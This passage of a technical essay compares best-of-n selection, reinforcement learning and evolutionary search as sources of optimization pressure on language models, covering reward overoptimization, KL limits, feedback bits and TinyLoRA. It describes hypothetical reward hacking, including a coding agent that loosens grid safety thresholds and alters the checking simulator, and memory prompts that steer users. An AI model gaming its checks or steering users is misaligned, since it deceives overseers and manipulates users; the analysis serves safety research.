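Theoretical work since then suggests that the training algorithms are at fault. For any limit on KL, an ideal policy achieves the highest possible average score. It multiplies the base policy's probability of each output by e^(r/λ), where r is the output's score and λ is a penalty on KL, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets this policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified class of models, that as n grows, best-of-n approaches the same policy. *BoNBoN Alignment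 for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-n beats the base policy n/(n + 1) of the time, which is always within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same KL.

So best-of-n has very little room for improvement in KL terms. Ideal reinforcement learning would do about equally well, but actual reinforcement learning does worse. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the ideal trade-off between score and KL on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every n they tried, while PPO and a newer algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. This confirms the 2022 finding with newer tools. It also means the finding could change, because a reinforcement learning algorithm that used KL as efficiently as best-of-n would probably overoptimize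 about as early.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the ideal gain, which is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They present this as disproving the earlier belief that gains grow with the square root of KL. The square root relationship doesn't hold in general, but it is exact when the scores are normally distributed, which is the case people usually have in mind. If the scores have standard deviation σ, both divergences then equal σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ, which equals σ√(2·KL).

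### The case against KL as a common measure

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods, for two reasons. Some changes to a policy, such as certain changes in phrasing, increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. A small, well-targeted change can also greatly alter behavior while adding very little KL.

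The second reason is more worrying. Suppose training raises the probability of some kind of output from one in a billion to 1%, without changing the relative probabilities of other outputs. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a slightly larger KL divergence, 0.19 nats, but by the n-fold bound it can raise its probability of producing that kind of output to at most two in a billion. Training therefore makes the output 5 million times as common as best-of-2 can make it.

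The reason is that KL averages over outputs, so making a rare output vastly more likely adds little to the KL as long as the output stays fairly rare. A KL limit can therefore become completely ineffective when extreme proxy scores are too common. If the proxy gives the one-in-a-billion output a score of 1,000, the same 0.15 nats raises the average proxy score by about 10, regardless of the output's true quality. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that training under a KL limit can fail badly in this way.

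Best-of-n is much safer in this respect. Zhang and colleagues show that if the chance of a score exceeding x shrinks like e^(−x^θ), the winning score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). A smaller θ means more extreme scores. The bound is the square root of log n when θ = 2, which is roughly the normal case, and the square of log n when θ = 1/2, which is faster but still limited growth. For training, they recommend replacing the KL limit with one on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability.

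In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes a more general argument that covers three ways of optimizing a language model system: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a persistent prompt or memory. With a given budget, each method can reach a certain class of policies. Wahi defines a policy's proxy gap as its average proxy score minus its average true score, and asks whether a class that extends farther from the base policy must contain a larger gap.

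His counterexample shows that it doesn't have to. It has three possible outputs, all equally likely under the base policy and all worthless. The proxy wrongly scores the second output 1 and correctly scores the others 0, so a policy's gap is the probability it assigns to the second output.

| Policy | First output | Second output | Third output | KL from base | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
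| Base | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

One method can reach only the base and far policies, and another can reach only the base and near policies. The largest gap is 0.333 for the first method and 0.4 for the second. The first moves about 20 times as far in KL but has less error to exploit, because it moves away from the proxy's mistake. The example is artificial, and the true score never falls in it, but it refutes the general claim.

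Two weaker claims do hold. If one class of policies contains another, its largest gap is at least as big as the other's. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the gap can change from its base value by at most M√(KL/2). But the average error can't change by more than M anyway, so this second bound is useless once KL reaches 2 nats, which happens in best-of-n at about 19 candidates.

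Wahi also analyzes a model with five possible outputs, whose results depend almost entirely on where the proxy goes wrong. When the errors are on two rare outputs, selection raises the true score from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8. The true score then falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n grows. A more restricted method, meant to represent prompting with a limited budget, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the output that the proxy overrates most. When the largest error is instead on the most common output, the restricted method also fails, dropping to a true score of 0.04. A tight limit on prompt edits therefore gives no protection against an exploit already close to the base policy.

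KL is still useful within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the fitted curves are smooth. A developer who uses the same algorithm on similar tasks can reasonably set a KL limit from experience, but has to find a new limit when the algorithm changes.

### The proxy score as a common axis

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how much optimization has occurred. Both methods try to raise it, and changes that don't affect it no longer count. The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score than when they plotted it against KL.

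Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues don't explain the higher peak. One possibility is that reinforcement learning can build up good behavior that the starting policy would almost never produce in a single draw, but the experiment doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, the higher peak counts against the idea that training is simply a more dangerous version of selection.

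The proxy score isn't a perfect common measure either. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the proxy score at any given KL rose, but the gold score didn't measurably improve. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore have equal proxy scores and different gold scores. The researchers warn that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found no formula that described the proxy scores well, although for both methods these scores eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

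The comparison also requires both methods to use the same proxy. Scores of 80 on two different memory benchmarks don't show which method applied more pressure. When a search over memory prompts and a reinforcement learning run use the same benchmark, they are easy to compare by recording a separate measure of what users actually need and comparing the two methods on it at equal benchmark scores.

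### How much optimization a proxy can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data behind their proxies but found no clean rule for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The two limits that Aouad and colleagues derived supply the missing rule. With M comparisons behind the proxy and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

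√min(log M, K)

More optimization therefore helps only while K is the smaller of the two.

The proof of the K part is short. It starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any function f of the outcome: the average of f under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold score, μ is its average under the base policy, and t is any positive number. If R is normal with standard deviation σ, the average of e^f under the base policy is e^(t²σ²/2), and so

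t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best value of t gives the limit σ√(2K). The proof does not depend on how the optimizer works, so the limit holds for every method.

The log M part comes from the limited number of answers that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given question, about 2pM of those are relevant on average. In the model, scores are independent, so the data carry no information about an answer that appears in none of the comparisons, and choosing one gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed that of the best of roughly 2pM independent draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The number of comparisons thus limits the gain in the same way as the number of candidates, so a developer who doubles the comparisons can justify roughly doubling n.

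The independence assumption is strong, since real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. The parameter p represents this generalization only crudely, so the experimental fit is more important than the proof.

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They paired the answers, and their 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the resulting 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score achieved at any n.

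For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. Returns to data clearly diminish very fast, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0% and the difference was not statistically significant. With larger proxies and clean labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M. When the researchers added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95%, and log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

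The scores in the experiment weren't quite normal either. For four prompts the researchers examined closely, the distributions had longer lower tails than upper ones. The law still fit, which is mildly encouraging for using it where the proof's conditions don't hold.

The law also held, with an almost identical fit, when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalized policy, which they call an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But they calculated this policy by reweighting the same 8,192 answers per prompt and trained no policy, so the result doesn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that Gao and colleagues found to be wasteful. It supports the narrower conclusion that selection and ideal training reach the same limit when they use the same proxy. The experiment also tests only how high the gold score peaks, and the law doesn't cover how quickly the score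 falls afterwards.

### When overoptimization becomes catastrophic

In all these experiments, overoptimization led only to bad answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when strong optimization of an imperfect objective would lead to disaster. It considers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and receives a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could raise its score by loosening the safety thresholds, and then alter the simulator that is supposed to catch such changes.

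Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes and acts more or less at random. It is useless but mostly harmless, because it can't do much. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it. They assume the second is far worse, and they count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

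Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy must contain for a perfect optimizer to stay above the threshold. It is

(1/p) × KL(threshold, baseline)

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one that does so with probability slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary objective. The formula divides by p because the designer can't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes to cover the alternatives.

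With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a billion, it is 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get impossible quantities for the coding agent by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Those are rough guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, but realistic generalization remains an open problem.

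The theorem applies to an agent that finds the true maximum of its proxy, which best-of-n from a harmless base policy does not. By the n-fold bound, choosing among 1,000 draws makes a catastrophic outcome at most 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It states that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive amount of pressure improve on an uninformed agent, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies do better than others in the actual environment. The result doesn't specify how much pressure is safe. The reassurance about best-of-n is weaker when the candidates are themselves capable agents, because the danger comes from competence and a single draw may already be good at achieving extreme outcomes.

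Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting pressure and also updating the objective while the agent works. The reinforcement learning formula gives an idea of how much updating could help. Gao and colleagues imagine splitting a total distance d into k equal stages and training a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. Assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by βd log k. With the coefficients from the worked example, four stages would raise the gold score from its peak of 0.74 to 1.76 at the same total distance. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail once the stages become very short. Fresh labels would leave the α term unchanged, so the loss from ordinary noise would remain.

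## How much information does gradient training take from its feedback?

A search that picks the best of 1,000 memory prompts takes at most 10 bits from their scores. The comparable figure for gradient training is the number of bits of feedback that reach the weights, and this depends mostly on the kind of feedback. Per token, worked examples can carry about a thousand times as much information as rewards for right answers.

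### Bits in an example and bits in a reward

In supervised training, the less the model expected a token, the more information that token carries. A token the model gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the average for language model datasets at around 1 bit per token. At that rate, a worked solution of 300 tokens carries about 300 bits. A model would have to store roughly that much to memorize the solution word for word, but less than that is worth learning because many of the bits concern phrasing.

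Estimates of how much the weights can retain vary widely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of capacity for each token of its training data. This assumes that each parameter (a single number among the weights) holds about 30 bits. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce the estimate to 0.2 bits per token.

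In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the evaluator often returns only a 1 or a 0 for the whole attempt. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the reward R carries

H(R) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. If the model always succeeds or always fails, the reward carries nothing. It follows that k attempts at one prompt supply at most k·H(R) bits, however long the attempts are. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, use this limit to explain why reinforcement learning might need only very small changes to a model.

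Thinking Machines gives a short proof that the limit applies to the weights as well. In the standard method, the policy gradient, each update multiplies the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more probable by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. Anyone can compute the direction from the model without knowing the reward, so only the advantage carries information about what the evaluator rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log2 B bits of that information, regardless of the model's size. The proof covers only policy gradient methods, and a method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could take in more information.

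Thinking Machines used the limit to predict how small an update could be. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. The smallest ordinary adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Training this adapter worked as well as training all 8 billion weights, as predicted.

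### How one reward changes thousands of tokens

A reward for a whole attempt doesn't identify which steps led to it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and the policy gradient handles it crudely, by applying the same reward to every token in the attempt.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Training then makes every token in the right attempt more probable, including irrelevant remarks, and every token in the wrong ones less probable, including correct steps. If all four attempts were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out that such groups contribute no gradient.

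This works because the errors average out over many attempts. Suppose half of all attempts include a check of the arithmetic, and that attempts succeed 60% of the time with the check and 40% without it. The overall success rate is then 50%, so attempts with the check have an average advantage of 0.1. The uncertainty in that average is about 0.05 over 100 such attempts and about 0.005 over 10,000. A turn of phrase that doesn't affect success has an average advantage of zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward checking, while its changes to the phrasing mostly cancel.

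Gradient training can also use the same attempts to estimate the effect of every other habit that varies among them. Selection accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole, so it doesn't require working out which part of a memory prompt produced the score, but it also provides no information about the parts. With 90,000 test runs, a developer could try 1,000 memory prompts 90 times each. A complete ranking of the prompts would contain about 8,500 bits, but best-of-n keeps only the identity of the top prompt.

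### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues tested how little a model needs to store in order to benefit from reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA cannot go below millions of parameters for a model of this size, because it adds to each weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices whose length depends on the model's width. An earlier variant, LoRA-XS, first breaks W into its most important directions, written as U, Σ and V, and trains only a small square matrix R that recombines them. The new method, TinyLoRA, also replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

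W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the u numbers in v and leaves the matrices P₁ to Pᵤ fixed. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, which contains 7,500 school math word problems. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, and rewarded only exact answers. They tried seven learning rates and kept the best for each update size, so the experiment also included just under 3 bits of selection.

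With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% accuracy and supervised training reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

The paper gives two accuracies for the untrained model, so the size of these gains is less certain than the comparison between methods. The text gives 76%, which would mean that training 13 parameters added 15 points. The table of harder benchmarks lists 88.2% for the same model, and 76.0% for a smaller one with 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning comes out ahead with either baseline, but against 88.2% its gain is only about 3 points, and the supervised runs made the model worse.

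The harder benchmarks show larger gains. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems with eight attempts at each.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

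On average, training 13 parameters achieved 66% of the improvement from training every weight, and training 196 achieved 87%. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another group's study, so differences in testing may explain some of the gap. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Still, the pattern holds across benchmarks, and a 10-point improvement on MATH-500 is unlikely to be noise.

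### From 90,000 rewards to 208 bits

The GSM8K experiment used 7,500 problems with four attempts each, repeated over three passes. This produced 90,000 rewards, which carried at most 90,000 bits. The actual total was lower because the model usually succeeded. At a constant success rate of 88%, the total would be at most about 48,000 bits, and lower still if some problems were much easier for the model than others.

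But the 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), so the finished model can't have retained more than that much information from the rewards, or about one bit for every 430 attempts. Most of the feedback must have been redundant or irrelevant to the final update.

The 208 bits are more fairly compared with the 10 bits from a search over 1,000 memory prompts, since both are upper limits on how much the finished system can depend on its feedback. The first is about 21 times the second, a far smaller ratio than the 9,000 between the rewards and the search. The difference is still large, because 208 bits have about 4 × 10^62 possible settings, more than any search could test.

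The storage size is an upper limit on how much selection the result requires, because many settings of the weights might reach the same accuracy. If one setting in a thousand reached 91%, random guessing would find one after 1,000 tries on average, and the result would be only about 10 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. Experiments with random weight search are a better guide to how much selection the result actually requires.

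The update may contain much less than 208 bits of useful information. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained 3,984 TinyLoRA parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model, then rounded each to one of five values, or about 2.3 bits. The rounded parameters kept 84% to 97% of the performance of a much larger adapter. At the same precision, 13 parameters would take about 30 bits, equivalent to choosing from about a billion candidates. This estimate is speculative because rounding may do more harm with so few parameters. Morris and colleagues found that more precise numbers worked better even among updates of equal size in bytes.

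Small updates also can't memorize much. Zhu and colleagues prove that if an update takes C bits to describe and the training set has m independent problems, accuracy on new problems is unlikely to be much more than √(C ln 2 / 2m) below training accuracy. Their updates take roughly 9,000 bits and the training set has over 400,000 problems, so this margin is about 8 percentage points. For a search over 1,000 memory prompts with 1,000 independent test tasks, similar reasoning gives a margin of about 7 points at 95% confidence.

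This guarantee does not protect against cross-session steering, which can raise scores with new users too. The proof also assumes a fixed distribution of tasks, but steering changes that distribution. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and deployment.

### What a small update can bring out

The 26-byte update probably works like the 15-character instruction "Answer in Welsh", which completely changes a model's output, but only if the model already knows Welsh. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

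Differences between models support this explanation. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. This may be because Qwen saw similar problems during its original training. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), TinyLoRA with four or fewer trained parameters changed the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points on the two main tasks. Under the same limit, Qwen2.5-7B kept much of the gain from ordinary LoRA, so the 13-parameter result depends partly on the use of Qwen.

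*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to imitate models that had already been through reinforcement learning, using 100 problems and changing less than 0.5% of the parameters. For four pairs of models, the adapters matched the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH-500. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly changed which of its existing options the model chose at a few decision points.

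A small number of bits can also improve a model a lot if they all concern the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which describes itself as speculative, argues that supervised training supplies many bits, mostly about predicting incidental words, whereas a reward supplies one bit about success. Morris and colleagues explain their supervised results similarly, arguing that an adapter with 13 parameters cannot store the wording of thousands of solutions and that nothing in a solution marks which parts matter.

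208 bits may not be enough to teach behavior the model lacks. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes another experiment, in which a model was taught about a company's internal documents. The untrained model answered 18% of questions about them correctly, and supervised training on the documents raised this to 43%. A right-or-wrong reward could hardly have taught the model those facts, because it would have had to guess each one before training could reinforce it.

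The same problem arises with strategies. If an attempt uses a successful strategy with probability one in a million, and nothing else earns a reward, 90,000 attempts have only a 9% chance of including a success. Until the first success, reinforcement learning is no more likely than best-of-n to find the strategy. After a success, the update makes the strategy somewhat more likely in later attempts, so further successes come sooner. Training can also reach a rare strategy through common ones that earn partial rewards.

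For memory searches, it therefore matters whether models can already steer users or would have to learn how. Current models were trained on a great deal of text about persuasion and customer ratings, and they can follow an instruction to encourage one kind of request over another. Steering users is thus probably closer to an ability they already have than to a new one, and a short memory prompt could bring it out.

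### Feedback on every token

A reward for each token would remove much of the credit assignment problem, and on-policy distillation is one way to provide it. A student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model evaluates every token. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Thinking Machines compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won, and distillation to having every move graded.

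One experiment compared reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher. A model was first trained with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same performance in fewer than 10 steps, with about 50 to 100 times less computation overall. In another run, training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem was enough to approximately match the teacher.

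The shortcut requires a teacher that already has the strategy, so it speeds up learning the strategy but not finding it. Thinking Machines concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation for search, which makes it more like selection than one might expect of a gradient method.

Dense feedback also works in very small adapters. Zhu and colleagues found that distillation into their TinyLoRA adapters produced about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps. The poor supervised results from Morris and colleagues therefore can't be due to dense feedback alone. Their supervised training used solutions the model had not written, while distillation gives feedback on the model's own attempts.

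But counting tokens exaggerates the advantage. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) saved 64 attempts at one mathematics problem and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on portions of different lengths. Lengthening these portions from the first 1,024 tokens to as many as 7,168 barely improved accuracy on other problems.

Training on the later tokens still helped. Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. This reduced the gap between student and teacher by about 92% on the trained block and by 46.5% to 70.4% on the others, where the student had received no feedback. The student was therefore learning largely the same thing from different blocks. The gradients from different blocks also overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 for mathematics and 0.68 for code,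 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. What was specific to later blocks varied greatly from one attempt to another.

Feedback on 7,000 tokens therefore supplies far less than 7,000 times as much usable information as one reward. Yao and colleagues took advantage of this redundancy by stopping attempts at random lengths, mostly short ones. Accuracy in mathematics rose slightly, and each update used about 45% of the usual compute.

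Other methods produce dense feedback without a stronger teacher. In Liu, Shi and colleagues' *SRPO* (2026), a model reviews its own attempt and the outcome, then writes a few points of advice. With that advice in its prompt, the model teaches a version of itself that doesn't see the advice. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with about a quarter of the computation GRPO needed. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) similarly uses a model's revisions to turn a single 0-or-1 reward into token-level feedback concentrated on likely mistakes.

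The evaluator in such methods may still supply only one bit per attempt. The rest of the information comes from the model's existing knowledge of why attempts fail, so the feedback is only as good as the model's diagnosis. The same is true when a language model reads earlier transcripts before proposing memory prompts, and a search over 1,000 such proposals can draw far more than 10 bits from its feedback.

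## Does pressure add up over generations of evolutionary search?

Pressure can add up over generations because each round starts from what the last one selected. Suppose a developer can test 200 memory prompts. Testing them all at once and keeping the best applies 7.6 bits of selection. Testing ten at a time for 20 rounds, with each round varying the last winner, applies 3.3 bits per round, or 66 bits in total. How much of those 66 bits a search achieves depends on the variants the proposer generates in later rounds and how much of each gain survives.

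### Counting bits per generation

Both plans use truncation selection, which ranks the candidates in each generation and keeps a fixed share from the top. Keeping a share s nominally supplies log2(1/s) bits per generation, so keeping the top half supplies 1 bit. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this count to animals. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight and supplies 3 bits per generation.

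The 66 bits are an upper limit. By the n-fold bound, each round makes any particular winner at most 10 times as likely as random selection would. These factors multiply, so 20 rounds can make a final prompt at most 10^20 (about 2^66) times as likely as 20 rounds of random selection would. The KL divergence is at most 40 bits, compared with 6.2 bits for one round of selection from 200 candidates.

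To get near the ceiling, a search needs new, useful variation in every round, and its gains have to carry over to the next generation with little loss to harmful edits. Suppose each edit changes a prompt's true score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average change is zero, taking the best of 200 edits in a single round gains about 5.5 points, while 20 rounds of best-of-10 gain about 62. But most edits to a working prompt probably make it worse. If the average edit lowers the score by 3 points, the single round still gains about 2.5 points, while the 20 rounds gain only about 1.6 in total. Keeping the parent whenever none of its offspring scores higher raises the 20-round gain to about 10 points, because the score then can't fall from one round to the next.

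The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) analyze a much more favorable case in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each candidate closes a random fraction of the remaining gap between current and ideal behavior, up to some maximum. If the maximum is one half, a single round of 200 candidates roughly halves the gap, and even 2,000 candidates could not close more than half. Splitting the 200 into twenty rounds of 10 typically leaves about five millionths of the gap. The model assumes that every candidate moves in the right direction, which is rarely true of edits to a prompt.

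In practice, evolutionary searches often gain little from repeated rounds. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at equal cost. Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Editing a good Heilbronn program keeps producing better ones, whereas on the other four tasks a fresh attempt was almost as useful as an edit. A developer therefore needs to check whether a task rewards gradual improvement before assuming that 20 rounds apply much more pressure than one.

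### How fast selection can store information

Biologists have studied the same question about genomes since at least Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Kimura measured genetic information much as Yudkowsky later measured optimization, by how unlikely a genome was to arise by chance. He found that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while it replaces one gene variant with a better one. He estimated that higher animals have gained around 10^8 bits over the past 500 million years, or about a fifth of a bit per year.

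Selection can work much faster when organisms recombine their genes. In a 2003 textbook chapter called "Why have sex?", the physicist David MacKay counted how many sites in a genome have the right value. He found that selection adds about one correct site per generation without recombination, but can add a number proportional to the square root of the genome's length when genes recombine. This is because one descendant can inherit improvements that arose in different individuals, which would otherwise compete with each other.

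In a population whose genomes have 10,000 sites, half of them correct by chance, the number of correct sites per individual has a standard deviation of 50. Breeding from the better half therefore raises the average by about 40. If recombination maintains the variation and mutation is negligible, ten generations raise the average from 5,000 to about 5,400. This change is a KL divergence of about 46 bits, compared with the nominal 10 bits from halving the population ten times. The nominal figure counts one choice per generation, but a recombined genome combines the results of choosing many parents.

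Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general limit for asexual populations:

information gained per generation ≤ N × C

Here N is the population size, and C measures variation in fitness as the KL divergence between choosing a parent by fitness and choosing one at random. C is at most the variance of relative fitness divided by ln 2. The limit doubles when each offspring has two parents chosen by fitness.

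This limit is tight only when selection is weak. A population can then gain up to N bits per unit of C, summed over generations. When selection is so strong that only one individual in a population of 100 breeds, the population gains log2 100 = 6.6 bits, as in best-of-100, but C is also 6.6, so it gains only one bit per unit. Hledík and colleagues explain that much of the effect of strong selection is on the route a population takes, such as how quickly a variant spreads, which doesn't affect the final genome.

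A developer's budget goes mainly to evaluations, not to variation in fitness, so this isn't an argument for selecting as weakly as possible. However, Hledík and colleagues note that selecting too hard in breeding or in a genetic algorithm increases the immediate gain but reduces later gains, because it uses up diversity. A search that keeps several memory prompts per round can also combine their best rules. Similarly, evolution strategies, which change model weights at random, pool the results of many candidates.

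Mutation limits how much information a population can keep. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, the computer scientist Watkins imagines a prisoner who sends a message by selectively breeding flies and releasing them. Her accomplice catches one fly and reads its genome. The maximum length of her message resembles the maximum amount of information a search can write into the one program that a developer deploys.

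Without recombination, breeding only from the best of N offspring preserves an amount of information proportional to log N divided by the mutation rate. If each site mutates once in 1,000 generations and the genome is very long, Watkins's equations give about 1,700 bits for 10 offspring and 5,400 for 200. With free recombination in a large population, keeping the top half preserves about 115,000 bits. That amount grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which may explain why Yudkowsky's simulation of sexual reproduction didn't match the much stricter limit he had argued for in his post. Wei Dai's version of the program showed the same inverse-square relation.

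Evolutionary search over software can avoid Watkins's limit by keeping an exact copy of the best program so far. Bad edits then waste evaluations but don't destroy earlier progress, as long as the search correctly identifies the best program.

### How selection changes traits that nobody scores

Selecting for a high score also changes any trait that varies with the score. *Is information a selectable trait?* (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014) describes the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two terms, the covariance between the trait and fitness and the average change from parent to offspring, for instance through mutation. The second term is often negative for useful traits. In the paper's experiments with self-copying computer programs, selection acted strongly on how much information the programs held about their environment, weakly on their length, and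 not at all on a neutral marker.

For truncation selection, the covariance term becomes a simple product:

change in trait = i × r × σ

The selection intensity i is how many standard deviations above average the selected candidates score. It is 0.80 for the top half, 1.54 for the best of 10 and 2.75 for the best of 200. The other factors are the correlation r between trait and score and the trait's standard deviation σ. The formula assumes that the trait changes linearly with score, by an average of r standard deviations for each standard deviation of score.

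Suppose memory prompts differ in the share of easy requests that users bring, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that this share has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 prompts then raises the share by about 1.8 points on average. If each round's new prompts inherited the earlier increase and still varied as much, ten rounds would raise the share from 60% to 78%, possibly without the developer ever having looked at the mix of requests.

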